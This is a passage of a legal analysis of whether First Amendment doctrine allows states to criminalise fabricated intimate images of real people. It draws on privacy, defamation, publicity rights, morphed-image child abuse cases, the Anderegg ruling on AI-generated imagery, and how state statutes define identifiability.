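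| Indiana, *Katz* (2022) | Knew or should have known of no consent | None | No separate element; defendant must have received the image directly from the subject or taken it in the subject's presence | Reports of crime, investigations, court orders, private backups | Upheld 5–0 under strict scrutiny; case sent back to the trial court |

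## Whether the reasons for banning real images also cover fabricated ones

In all four state supreme court cases, a camera had recorded what the pictures showed. The courts upheld the laws on authentic images because those laws protect private facts. A defendant who posts a synthetic image can argue that the rulings do not support a law against such images, because they reveal no private fact when the body shown belongs to another person or to nobody.

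The argument is valid, but it overstates how much the courts relied on privacy, and it is much stronger when applied to obvious fakes than to convincing ones.

### What the courts were protecting

Privacy mattered a great deal in the cases on real images, especially in Illinois and Vermont, but that part of the reasoning does not fit fabricated images because they do not disclose private facts. Similarly, a man who falsely says his neighbor is ill may have defamed her, but he has not disclosed her medical records.

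The courts also relied on what happens to victims after publication, and this reasoning applies whether or not the picture is real. A school that fires a teacher over a sex video is reacting to what the video appears to show, so a convincing fake would get her fired too. Most people cannot reliably spot deepfakes. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, cites a review of 56 papers that found people's overall accuracy at detecting them to be 55.54 percent, little better than chance.

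The remark about private speech in *Snyder* also applies to fabricated images, at least those of ordinary people, because a fake nude of a classmate adds no more to public debate than a real one.

### Whether a fake can invade privacy

A fake nude can push a woman into disclosing facts that privacy law protects, because viewers may believe the picture shows her real body. To persuade an employer that it is false, she may have to describe what she looks like undressed, or say where she was and with whom.

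Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, two law professors who helped develop the case for intimate-image laws, take a broader view of privacy. According to *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, they see it as control over one's personal life as well as secrecy. Citron uses "sexual privacy" to mean people's authority over their physical and emotional boundaries, which she thinks they need to form an identity and trust intimate partners. On this view, someone who publishes a fake nude of a woman has decided for her that strangers will see her naked, and it matters little that the body is invented. Citron was also an early writer on fabricated images, and *Deep Fakes* (2019), which she wrote with Bobby Chesney, includes extortion and sexual exploitation among the harms. Much like the Illinois majority, Franks argues that protecting privacy also protects the victim's speech.

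This account explains why victims feel wronged, but courts would have to go further than they have to accept it. A general right to control how other people depict you would let politicians block cartoons of themselves, so a state would have to limit the right to cases of sexual exposure, where legal protection is older. Voyeurism laws punish a man who peers through a bathroom window even if he learns nothing he could not have guessed, because the wrong is the unwanted exposure. The analogy is imperfect, since the voyeur sees a real body and publishes nothing. A statute based on this interest would require a recognizable person, nudity or sexual conduct, a realistic picture, distribution to others and a lack of consent.

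Prosecutors can make the more practical argument that if only authentic images are criminal, every defendant can say his picture is fake, and a jury may be unable to tell. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, where the government wanted to ban computer-generated images partly because they made real child abuse material harder to prosecute. The Court answered that a government may not ban lawful speech as a way of reaching unlawful speech. A state can mention the problem of proof in its findings but should not rely on it to justify the law.

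### Defamation and false light

If a synthetic image passes for a real one, a state can argue that it is punishing a damaging falsehood, and defamation is already unprotected speech. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, published by the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that pornographic deepfakes often meet the basic elements of defamation because they convey something false about the victim to other people and tend to damage her reputation.

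Courts may still hesitate to find defamation. Some ask whether a statement *should* lower a person's reputation, as well as whether it would. Posing nude is arguably nothing to be ashamed of, so a progressive judge could conclude that falsely claiming someone did so is not defamatory. The victim would then have no remedy, even though her employer may still hold the prejudice that the judge rejects.

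False light is a closer match. This privacy tort covers publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of someone, whether or not it damages their reputation. Rebecca Tushnet, a First Amendment scholar at Harvard, mentions it as one source of liability for people who spread fake nudes, in the Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026). But courts in several states refuse to recognize the tort, including those in Minnesota, Texas, Florida and Virginia, all of which now have laws on synthetic images. Minnesota's supreme court rejected it in *Lake v. Wal-Mart* (1998), a case brought by two women who said that a photograph of them naked in a shower had circulated after they took the film to a store for developing. The court accepted the other privacy torts but thought that false light largely duplicated defamation and, where it went further, created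 more tension with the First Amendment. Minnesota would therefore have difficulty citing false light as a tradition that supports its law, because its own highest court rejected the tort partly on free speech grounds.

A statute that relied on either theory would have to cover only images that viewers would reasonably take as real. In a criminal case, the state would probably also have to prove that the defendant knew the image was false or ignored an obvious risk that it was. Someone who labeled his image as fake could therefore escape punishment, and so could someone who shared a fake while honestly believing it was real. A statute that punishes both authentic and synthetic images closes the second gap, because the prosecution does not have to prove what the defendant believed about the image's origin. Falsity alone is also not enough to justify a ban, because the Supreme Court refused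 in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) to treat lies in general as unprotected.

### Appropriation of likeness

The American right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name and likeness, emerged in the late nineteenth century in response to portable cameras and mass media. Goodyear (2026) argues in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that the right was originally meant to protect people's dignity as well as their financial interests, which would make it a good model for deepfake laws.

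In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertising posters without her consent. The next year the state legislature passed a statute that lets people sue over the use of their picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and makes such use a misdemeanor. Georgia's supreme court recognized a similar right in 1905, for a man whose photograph had appeared in an insurance advertisement. Rothman's *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026) cites the Georgia ruling and the New York dissent among the sources of a longstanding understanding that people have both liberty and property rights in their own likeness. Because *Stevens* makes states look for a tradition of regulation, a criminal statute from 1903 is useful to them.

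The Supreme Court has weighed the right of publicity against the First Amendment only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). Hugo Zacchini was a human cannonball whose act lasted about 15 seconds. A reporter filmed the whole act at an Ohio county fair after Zacchini asked him not to, and a television station showed it on the evening news. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not excuse the station from liability. It reasoned that people who can watch the whole act at home have less reason to pay for it, and that the prospect of being paid encourages performers to develop acts, much as copyright encourages writers.

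*Zacchini* is weaker support for laws against fabricated images than its frequent citation suggests. Zacchini wanted people to pay to see his act, and the station showed a real event. The victim of a synthetic image gave no performance and wants the image removed rather than a share of the proceeds.

Two federal appeals courts came closer in 2013, in cases that Rothman also cites. Former college quarterbacks sued Electronic Arts over football video games whose digital players shared their build, jersey number and position. The plays in the games were simulated, and the courts still let the claims proceed over the company's First Amendment defense. These may be the best precedents for letting a state act against a realistic digital depiction of a real person doing something he never did. But the plaintiffs were well-known athletes with civil claims against a company that profited from their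 likenesses.

*Sarver v. Chartier* (2016) supports the opposite conclusion. An Army bomb-disposal expert sued the makers of *The Hurt Locker*, a film about the Iraq war, claiming that its main character depicted him. The Ninth Circuit held that California's right of publicity, as he tried to use it, was a content-based restriction that failed strict scrutiny. It distinguished *Zacchini* because the expert had not built a performance or a marketable identity that the state had reason to protect. Most victims of nudification tools have not done so either, but they could reply that the film dealt with a war, whereas a fake nude of a private person concerns no public matter.

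Feldman (2026), in *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault*, argues that the common-law right to control the commercial use of one's image should support a ban on using anyone's photograph to make a fake depiction of them. That right mostly concerns advertising, so this would extend it considerably. A ban worded that way would also cover a good deal of political satire.

A statute based on the older law would have to require that the defendant used the likeness for trade or gained some advantage. It could cover the operators of nudification sites and the forum members who, according to Louk, take cryptocurrency for custom fakes of celebrities, but it would not cover a student who sends his friends a fake of a classmate for free.

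### Harassment and dignity

Harassment laws fit some cases well. A man who sends a woman fake nudes of herself every day is harassing her, whatever the pictures show. But these laws usually require a course of conduct, and they mainly cover messages sent to the victim. A single post to a public website is neither repeated nor addressed to her, and she may not learn of it for months. To rely on the government's interest in preventing harassment, a statute would have to require an intent to harass, so it would not cover people who make fakes for their own amusement or for an audience.

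Skeptics sometimes argue that rules on harassment and bullying are enough, but the case of Westfield High School in New Jersey seems to show that new AI laws are needed. Boys there circulated AI-generated nudes of 14-year-old Francesca Mani and other girls. The school suspended those responsible for no more than two days, and the district later had to extend its bullying policy to cover harassment with AI. Kauer, in *Government AI regulation could censor protected speech online*, published by FIRE, takes that extension as evidence that new AI laws are redundant. However, school policies don't give adults a way to complain.

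Advocates care most about dignity, but American law supports that interest least. Tushnet finds the argument that people use these images to degrade women in particular powerful. She also notes the reply that sexual mockery is a common form of political speech, as in the pornography about Marie Antoinette that circulated before the French Revolution. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court similarly refused to let a public figure recover damages for a parody merely because it was outrageous. A statute against "degrading" pictures would be both vague and broad.

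Benjamin Sobel thinks states have been defending something close to a dignity law under other names. In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026), he observes that these laws refer to "forgeries" and "false" images, but the typical law also covers pictures that a reasonable viewer can easily tell from a real recording. Most of the laws also don't let a defendant escape liability by adding a disclaimer, according to law professor Jacob Noti-Victor's review of the article in Jotwell. Defamation and false light therefore can't fully explain the laws. The tort of disclosing private facts doesn't explain them either, because fabricated images disclose no true facts. Sobel concludes that the laws punish a depiction because it is outrageous, a kind of restriction that the First Amendment disfavors.

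He thinks that pornographic deepfakes do harm whether or not anyone believes them, but he warns that a reason for regulating photographs, which record events, may not justify regulating deepfakes, which only depict them. Noti-Victor uses written fantasies to illustrate the problem. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer known as the "cannibal cop", wrote online about kidnapping and eating women he knew, and the courts threw out his conspiracy conviction because the evidence did not show that he meant to do it. If the state cannot punish a graphic story about a real woman, it has to explain why it can punish a picture that everyone knows is invented.

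Realism is probably the best explanation for treating fabricated images differently from written stories. A reader always knows that a story is a story, but a lifelike picture can look authentic to someone who never saw the label. Rothman argues that being placed in pornography humiliates the person shown even when nobody is deceived, though the scale of the harm may differ. Tushnet suggests that AI has changed the scale and realism of an ancient kind of fantasy so much that the result may be different in kind. This is plausible, but no court has to accept it, and a state would be relying on it for the images to which the rulings on authentic images apply least.

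Free speech scholars disagree about how far the First Amendment lets states ban these images. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment specialist, accepts that a narrow law on authentic images could be constitutional. In 2005 he set his students a problem about fabricated ones, which he has since republished on The Volokh Conspiracy as *Inserting People into Porn Movies*. He predicted software that could put anyone's face and voice into a pornographic film and asked, without giving an answer, whether the state could ban the software, its use without the subject's consent, or the sharing of the results, even if upholding a ban meant changing First Amendment law. John Humbach, another law professor, appears to think that even a ban on sharing authentic images is unconstitutional, so he would presumably reject one on synthetic images too.

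Critics can also object that a law limited to sexual images ignores similar harms. Tushnet's example is a fake picture of the singer Billie Eilish giving a Nazi salute, and Rothman warns that laws aimed at a single context may fail because they cover too little. States can fairly respond that the Supreme Court, in a 2015 decision on judicial candidates who ask for donations, said a state need not address every part of a problem at once.

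### Evidence of harm

A state will need evidence for whichever interest it chooses. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed only that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. Justice Garman made a similar complaint about the thin record in Illinois.

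The best-known surveys concern young people. In a 2024 survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, one in eight Americans aged 13 to 20 said they personally knew someone targeted by a deepfake nude. In another 2024 survey, by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 15 percent of high school students, which would be about 2.3 million, had heard of an intimate deepfake showing someone at their school during the previous school year. Louk, who reports both figures, thinks they are almost certainly higher now.

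These surveys show that the problem is widespread in schools, but they do not count victims. A thousand students at one school can all hear about a single fake, so many of those who answered yes may have been thinking of the same one. The surveys also provide very little information about adults, whom a general intimate-image law would mostly protect.

For adults, most of the figures measure supply and demand:

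| What researchers counted | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to nudification sites | September 2023 | 24 million |
| Deepfakes uploaded to 35 sites that host explicit ones | First nine months of 2023 | 113,000, up 54 percent on all of 2022 |
| Downloadable AI models built to depict a particular real person | 2025 | More than 34,000, with 96 percent aimed at women |

Louk reports the first and last of these figures, and MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports the second. According to Feldman, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has since generated and posted millions of sexualized images of real people, far more than the older counts.

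The surveys do not measure injury. Louk writes that even a noticeably fake image can damage the mental and physical health, reputation and finances of the person shown, and a state that wants to punish labeled fakes needs evidence for that claim above all. A legislature should therefore ask adult victims what happened at work and at home after the images appeared, whether viewers believed the images, and what the victims had already tried. It should include their answers in the statute's findings.

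### How states extended their laws

In 2025 South Carolina became the 50th state with a law against sharing authentic intimate images, according to the Harvard Gazette. Laws on synthetic images are harder to count because trackers count different things. 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* described Michigan in August 2025 as the 48th state to pass a deepfake law, but that total covers all kinds of deepfakes, including political ones. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 Present* counted 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes as of January 9, 2026. Some of the 46 protect only children, and 18 have passed laws covering both children and adults. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* lists measures that appear to cover adults in about two dozen states, and it omits the laws of Illinois and Michigan. So more than half the states probably protect adults,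 though not always with criminal penalties.

Some legislatures added fabricated images to an existing law, as Virginia did in 2019, when it became the first state to deal with them. Others created a separate offense.

| State and year | Method | What it covers | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Widened an existing offense | "Another person" now includes a recognizable person whose image the maker used to create or alter the picture | None before or after; the state must prove malice and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate |
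| Florida, 2022 | Separate offense | Realistic altered pictures that give an identifiable person someone else's nude body parts or computer-generated ones, or show sexual conduct that never took place | None |
| Minnesota, 2023 (section 617.262) | Separate offense | Realistic deepfakes showing an identifiable person's supposed intimate parts or sexual acts | Dropped; the law on authentic images still has one |
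| Texas, 2023 (section 21.165) | Separate offense | At first, sexual videos made with intent to deceive; a 2025 law covers sexually explicit material more generally | None |
| Illinois, 2023 | Widened an existing civil remedy | Private sexual images or digitally altered ones | Applies only to authentic images |

Adding a few words to an existing offense to cover fabricated images is quick, and it keeps elements such as Virginia's intent requirement, which courts tend to like. But other existing elements may make no sense for fabricated images. Minnesota's law on authentic images requires that the subject had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the picture, which cannot be determined for an event that never happened. If a legislature leaves such an element in place, a defendant can argue that the prosecution can never prove it.

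Indiana has a greater problem, since its law survived in *Katz* largely because it covered only pictures that the defendant took himself or got directly from the subject. Indiana amended the law in 2024, according to WashU Law's table, but that limit cannot work in any form for fabricated pictures, which nobody took. The exemptions for public and commercial nudity are also a problem. Someone who shares a professional model's published nudes has a good defense, since she agreed to their publication, but her agreement should not excuse a man who fabricates a sex scene with her face.

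When a state creates a separate offense for fabricated images, its drafters can choose new elements. Minnesota's offense, section 617.262, is typical. It drops the expectation of privacy and relies on realism and identifiability to keep the law narrow. That is sensible drafting, but *Casillas* upheld a statute with a privacy element, so it does not settle whether section 617.262 is narrow enough. The decisions on authentic images leave the same question open for most of these laws. They help a state show that its interest is compelling, but the new laws often lack the features that made the earlier ones narrow.

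Mohlin (2025) argues that statutes should define fabricated intimate images by the result and the harm it causes, not by how they are made. This seems right, because a law that covers only AI would not apply to someone who makes the same picture with ordinary editing software.

States have no agreed model to copy. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft common legislation, set up a committee on nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes in 2024, according to its *ULC 2024 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2024). Volokh had co-written the preceding study, and in December 2024 he sent the committee a memo confining the project to pornography. None of the four uniform acts the commission approved at its July 2026 meeting concerned deepfakes, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

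### What appellate courts have decided

The appellate rulings so far have involved minors. In October 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled in the case of a young teenager accused of using AI to make three classmates appear nude. The tool had combined their real faces and clothed bodies with computer-generated intimate parts. The court held that the state's law on child sexual abuse material did not cover such images until the legislature amended it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025) reports. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment would allow the prosecution, but its ruling shows the risk of expecting judges to extend a law written for authentic images to fabricated ones. Maryland's intermediate appeals court did reach the constitutional question in 2025 and upheld a ban on computer-generated sexual images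 of identifiable minors.

No appellate court appears to have ruled on whether a state synthetic-image law is constitutional in a case with an adult victim. A little-noticed decision may exist, since trial and intermediate courts handle most of these prosecutions. For now, a legislature should assume it will have to defend its law without a precedent involving adult victims.

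## Identifiability: real people and invented ones

Years before generative AI, American courts decided whether the government could punish someone for editing a child's face into a sexual picture. Their rulings are the closest appellate authority on synthetic intimate images of adults. Most of them depended on identifiability, meaning whether viewers could recognize a particular real child in the picture. A picture of an invented person damages nobody's reputation, so a state that bans it needs a justification other than harm to the person shown.

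### Why the Supreme Court protected invented children

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban beyond photographs of real children. It added any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, however it was made. It also added morphed images, which are innocent pictures of real children altered so that the children seem to be engaged in such conduct, and sexually explicit material advertised or described in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor. A first offense of possession carried up to five years in prison, and other offenses up to fifteen.

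A trade association for the pornography industry, a painter of nudes, an erotic photographer and the publisher of a book about nudism sued over the "appears to be" and "conveys the impression" provisions. None of them challenged the ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, as the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* noted after the ruling.

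In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down both challenged provisions. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the "appears to be" provision was not limited to obscene pictures and applied regardless of artistic value. Read literally, it covered a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene. It could also have covered a film of *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is 13, even if adults played both leads.

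The government argued that these pictures were no different from the images of real children that *Ferber* let states ban. Kennedy replied that *Ferber* depended on those images' links to a crime. Each image was a permanent record of a child's abuse, so every new copy hurt the child again, and sales paid for more abuse. A virtual picture, he wrote, "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The *Ferber* Court had even suggested that an artist who needed such a scene could use an adult who looked younger, which Congress had since made a crime too.

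The government also argued that abusers could use virtual pictures to lure children and that the pictures would strengthen the abusers' own desires. Kennedy answered that people can also lure children with candy and cartoons, and that the state may not ban speech merely because it might encourage a crime. The government further claimed that virtual pictures helped sustain the market for real ones. Kennedy found this implausible, since few pornographers would risk prison for abusing children if computer images sold just as well.

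The act let some defendants escape conviction by proving that they had used only adult actors. The Court saw serious constitutional difficulties in making a speaker prove that his speech is lawful, especially when he did not make the picture and may not know who is in it. It did not decide whether such a defense could ever save a law. A legislature drafting a law on synthetic images can avoid the problem by making the prosecution prove that the person shown is real.

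The Court did not rule on the ban on morphed images because nobody had challenged it. Kennedy did remark that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the ones in *Ferber*. The remark was not binding, but later courts gave it great weight.

### Real faces on other people's bodies

The main appellate rulings on morphed images split on whether the First Amendment protects them, although the defendant won only once.

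| Case | Conduct at issue | Whose body | Protected speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Bach* (Eighth Circuit, 2005) | Receiving | Another minor's | No | Prosecution allowed |
| *State v. Zidel* (New Hampshire, 2008) | Possessing | Adults' | Yes | Defendant won |
| *United States v. Hotaling* (Second Circuit, 2011) | Possessing | Adults' | No | Conviction upheld |
| *Doe v. Boland* (Sixth Circuit, 2012) | Making, and showing in court | An adult's in one of two pictures | No | $300,000 in damages upheld |
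| *United States v. Anderson* (Eighth Circuit, 2014) | Distributing | An adult's | Yes | Conviction upheld under strict scrutiny |
| *United States v. Mecham* (Fifth Circuit, 2020) | Possessing | Adults' | No | Conviction upheld |

John Hotaling made sexual pictures of six girls by putting their heads on the bodies of adult women. He took one girl's photographs from a computer he was repairing for her family, and the others from pictures his daughters and their friends had taken. He argued that no child had been involved in a sexual act and that the pictures only recorded his fantasies. Judge Restani (2011), in *US v. Hotaling*, wrote that the question was whether an image implicates the interests of an actual minor. The court reasoned that the adult bodies made no difference because the girls were the only recognizable people. Their reputations were at risk, and they suffered from knowing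 that an adult they trusted had used their pictures this way. No evidence showed that he had published the pictures, but he had coded them for a website and labeled many with the girls' first names, which the court took as preparation for distribution.

Three years earlier, New Hampshire's supreme court had ruled for the defendant on similar facts in *Zidel*. Restani distinguished that case partly because the defendant had not named the children. That distinction is weak, since she treated a recognizable face as enough. Sutton (2012), in *Doe et al. v. Boland*, drew a better one based on what each legislature wanted to prevent. The New Hampshire court understood its state's law as aimed at the harm children suffer when someone distributes images of live sexual performances, and a morphed image involves no live performance. Congress, however, had stated in its findings that altered pictures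 invade a child's privacy and damage her reputation. A legislature that extends an old law to fabricated images should therefore state the new harm it wants to prevent.

Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, testified for people accused of possessing child sexual abuse material. He edited stock photographs of two girls, aged five and six, into sexual scenes to show juries that a viewer cannot tell real pictures from altered ones. He displayed the results in two Ohio state proceedings and a federal trial in Oklahoma. The girls' parents found out and sued, and each girl received the statutory minimum of $150,000.

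Sutton used Boland's demonstration against him, reasoning that if nobody can tell a morphed image from a real one, the morphed image can do many of the same kinds of harm. He compared the harm to defamation, which injures a person without touching her. It did not matter that Boland had never sent the pictures to anyone electronically, or that the girls might never see them. Sutton also thought the pictures had little value as speech, because Boland could have made his point with virtual children or adults.

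The Eighth Circuit took a different approach in the case of Jeffrey Anderson, a Nebraska man who put the face of his 11-year-old half-sister on a picture of a woman having sex and sent it to the girl. He received a ten-year sentence, according to the ABA Journal's *8th Circuit rejects argument to dismiss federal child pornography indictment*. Nine years earlier, in *Bach*, the same court had allowed a prosecution over a picture that combined one boy's face with another minor's body. Before Anderson's appeal, the Supreme Court decided *Stevens*, an animal cruelty case that described *Ferber* as a special case tied to the abuse of children. The Eighth Circuit concluded that a morphed image is unprotected only if it depicts the sexual abuse of some minor. Anderson's did not, so the court treated it as protected speech, but it upheld his conviction under strict scrutiny.

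The Fifth Circuit rejected that reading of *Stevens*. Clifford Mecham had taken his computer to a repair technician, who found thousands of pictures of naked adults with children's faces. Mecham admitted that the faces belonged to his four granddaughters and said he wanted revenge on his family for cutting off contact. Police found more than 30,000 files.

In *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr*, Judge Costa (2020) accepted that *Stevens* had weakened one argument used by other courts, because a court can no longer declare speech unprotected just because it has little value. But the Supreme Court had also cited harm to children's reputations and emotional well-being in several cases, and *Stevens* did not mention that interest. Costa thought a lower court should not treat one paragraph in a case about animals as overruling that reasoning. He also pointed out that federal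 law has long banned lewd pictures of children's genitals even where no one abused the child, such as those a man took of his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera. If only pictures of abuse are unprotected, those prosecutions would be in doubt too.

Costa's argument was the better one for a lower court to follow, because the Supreme Court has never withdrawn the reputational rationale. The Eighth Circuit is more cautious about treating speech as unprotected, and the justices may eventually prefer its approach. They declined to hear Mecham's appeal, so the circuits still disagree.

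### Unprotected speech and speech that a state may still ban

Anderson and Mecham both lost, but one court called the images protected and the other did not. That difference affects what the government has to prove and how much it can ban.

If a kind of image is unprotected, the government can punish making, keeping or sending it without having to justify each prosecution or show that a milder law would not have worked. Punishment involving a protected image has to survive strict scrutiny, and a conviction for sending the image may survive where a conviction for keeping it would not.

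The grand jury charged Mecham only with possession, although he had also emailed videos to his oldest granddaughter. He argued that *Anderson* upheld a conviction for distribution, and that punishing possession does much less to protect a child's reputation. The Fifth Circuit did not have to address this argument because it held that morphed images are unprotected. It also left open whether someone who only keeps such images in private might have a separate defense based on the privacy of the home. In 2026 a federal appeals court considered that defense in a case about AI images.

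### Possession at home: *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023 Meta, Instagram's parent company, reported that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. The government alleges, as Judge Lee (2026) recounts in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, that Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and used written prompts to make hundreds of realistic pictures of young children naked or in sexual acts. The government concedes that the pictures do not show an actual child and that it cannot link them to one.

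Prosecutors charged him under a law that Congress passed in 2003, after *Free Speech Coalition*. The provisions they used apply only to obscene pictures, whether or not the child exists. The four counts were producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16 and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession count, and the government appealed.

The Seventh Circuit had to decide which of two older Supreme Court decisions applied to an obscene picture of an invented child. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police had found obscene films in a man's home. The Court held that a state may ban the sale of obscenity but may not punish someone merely for having it at home, because the state has no business controlling what a person reads or watches there. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let Ohio punish a man for possessing photographs of adolescents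 in sexually explicit positions. It reasoned that Ohio was protecting the children in the pictures and trying to destroy the market for such pictures, whereas Georgia had been trying to protect Stanley's mind.

The court followed *Stanley* and affirmed the dismissal on August 25, 2026. The full opinion appears in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government had argued that Anderegg's laptop and software reached him through interstate commerce, but the judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also wanted to limit *Stanley* to pictures of adults. The court held that *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

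The government then argued for following *Osborne* because offenders could use the images to groom children, the images might make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse material, and prosecutors would struggle to prove which pictures were real. The Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in 2002. It had left room for a ban if the government could show a much stronger connection between virtual images and abuse, but the judges found no new evidence in the government's brief, and their own review of the research was inconclusive.

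The ruling holds the law unconstitutional only as applied to possessing these images at home, and Anderegg still faces the production, distribution and transfer charges. It also does not protect people who receive obscene pictures of invented children. A jury convicted Eddie Seaton of that offense over animated images, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction because obscenity is unprotected whether or not the child is real. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*).

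All three judges in *Anderegg* had misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to modern image generators. In a separate opinion, Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. They recalled Justice Thomas's 2002 prediction that technology might make real abuse impossible to prove, and that the government might then have a compelling reason to restrict some virtual images. They also raised an argument the government had not made, that AI could increase demand for real abuse, the concern in *Osborne*, if developers need real abuse images to train image generators. According to Sobel's article on deepfakes, researchers had found hundreds of such images in a major training dataset.

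As of early December 2026, the ruling appears to stand without rehearing or Supreme Court review. The usual deadline for asking the Court to take the case was November 23, but a justice can extend it. Calvert (2026) argued that month in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the decision shows the Court needs to clarify how obscenity and child pornography law apply to generative AI.

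### What carries over to adults

*Anderegg* involved no identifiable person, so it offers little guidance on fake nudes of real people. The morphed-image cases are more useful to a state because they show that a fabricated picture can injure a real person even though what it depicts never happened. The reasoning about reputation in *Hotaling* and *Boland* does not depend on the victim's age.

The courts that called morphed images unprotected were placing them in an existing category, which the Supreme Court created to protect children. There is no equivalent for adults, and *Stevens* makes a new one unlikely. Sutton's remark that nobody needs a morphed image to make an artistic point is also less convincing for adults, because a satirist who wants to mock a senator has to depict that senator. Adults, unlike children, can legally consent to such pictures, so a law protecting adults has to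 make lack of consent an element.

A defendant may also quote an earlier ruling in the Boland litigation. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Acting as Expert Witness Violated Child Porn Law With Court Exhibits*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that Boland could lawfully have altered a picture of an adult to look like a minor in a sexual scene, and that the First Amendment protects such images unless they are obscene. A state can reply that the court was explaining which exhibits Boland could have used. No recognizable adult had complained, and the court was not considering a law on adults' intimate images.

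*Anderson* is therefore the best model for a state to follow. The court assumed that the image was protected speech, which is the safest assumption for a law covering adults, and still allowed a conviction. The case offers limited support on its own because the victim was 11 and the defendant sent the picture to her directly. Rulings from Minnesota and Indiana supply part of the missing support, because those courts applied the same demanding test and upheld laws against releasing authentic intimate images of adults. Together, the cases let a state argue that protecting adults from sexual exposure is a compelling interest, and that it remains one when the image is fabricated. No appellate court appears to have combined the two arguments yet.

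A law on adult images is most vulnerable to challenge when it bans possession. If a man may keep obscene films at home, it is hard to see why the state could jail him for keeping a fake nude of an adult that is not obscene and that he has shown to nobody. The state could cite *Osborne* and argue that his picture has a real victim, but that case concerned children and a market that paid for their abuse. A legislature would do better to punish disclosure, and could deal with the making of images separately, as Minnesota did with its nudification law.

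### Who counts as identifiable

Restani quotes the definition of an "identifiable minor" in the federal law on morphed images. The person must have been a minor when someone made or altered the picture, or the maker must have used a picture of the person as a minor. The person must also be recognizable as an actual person by "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark.

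The age requirement matters in cases like one tried in Springfield in June 2026. The Justice Department (2026) reported that the defendant had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors undergoing sexual abuse. A woman who is now an adult does not meet the definition unless the maker used a picture from her childhood. Prosecutors treated the images as obscene, and the jury convicted the defendant. Obscenity law does not require anyone to be recognizable, so it did not matter legally that the pictures showed real women.

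Legislatures have defined identifiability in several ways, which differ mainly in whether a name or caption can identify someone. The table shows how each definition would apply to a fabricated nude that shows no face or other recognizable feature but appears with a real woman's name. The Texas and Illinois provisions cover authentic images, so their results show what would happen if a state copied the wording into a law on synthetic images.

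| Law | What can identify the person | Unrecognizable body posted with a name |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law on morphed images of children | Face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic | Not covered, even if the person named is a child |
| Take It Down Act | Face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic displayed in connection with the image | Doubtful, because a name is not clearly such a characteristic |
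| Illinois and Minnesota | The image itself, or information displayed with it | Probably covered |
| Texas | Any accompanying or later information, including what other people supply in response | Probably covered, even if a stranger adds the name |

A real face on an invented body is the easiest case. All of these definitions cover it, and *Hotaling* and *Mecham* support treating the face as enough. The same reasoning answers a defendant who argues that a nudification tool's picture is not "of" the woman because the body is not hers.

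Drafters have to decide who must be able to recognize the person depicted. If the general public must, the law protects almost no one but celebrities. Minnesota's law requires only that the person depicted recognize herself, which protects victims well but also lets someone who mistakenly thinks she is depicted meet the requirement. A sensible middle course is to ask whether someone who knows the person would recognize her from the picture itself.

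Lookalikes are a harder case. An adult performer may happen to resemble a famous actress, and an image generator may invent a face that looks like somebody's colleague. The word "likeness" could cover both, since a jury might find that viewers recognized the actress. But the performer has a right to appear in her own films, and *Free Speech Coalition* protected images of adults who merely looked like minors. A picture should count as showing a real person only if the resemblance is deliberate or the defendant presents the picture as showing that person.

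Virginia's law requires that the maker used the victim's image to create or alter the picture, which excludes accidental resemblance but may also exclude some deliberate fakes. Someone can type an actress's name into an image generator and get a convincing fake without uploading a photograph of her. A prosecutor would then have to argue that the maker "used" her image because the developer trained the model on pictures of her. A simpler law would let the state prove deliberate resemblance with any evidence, including an uploaded photograph, a prompt containing her name or a message boasting about the result.

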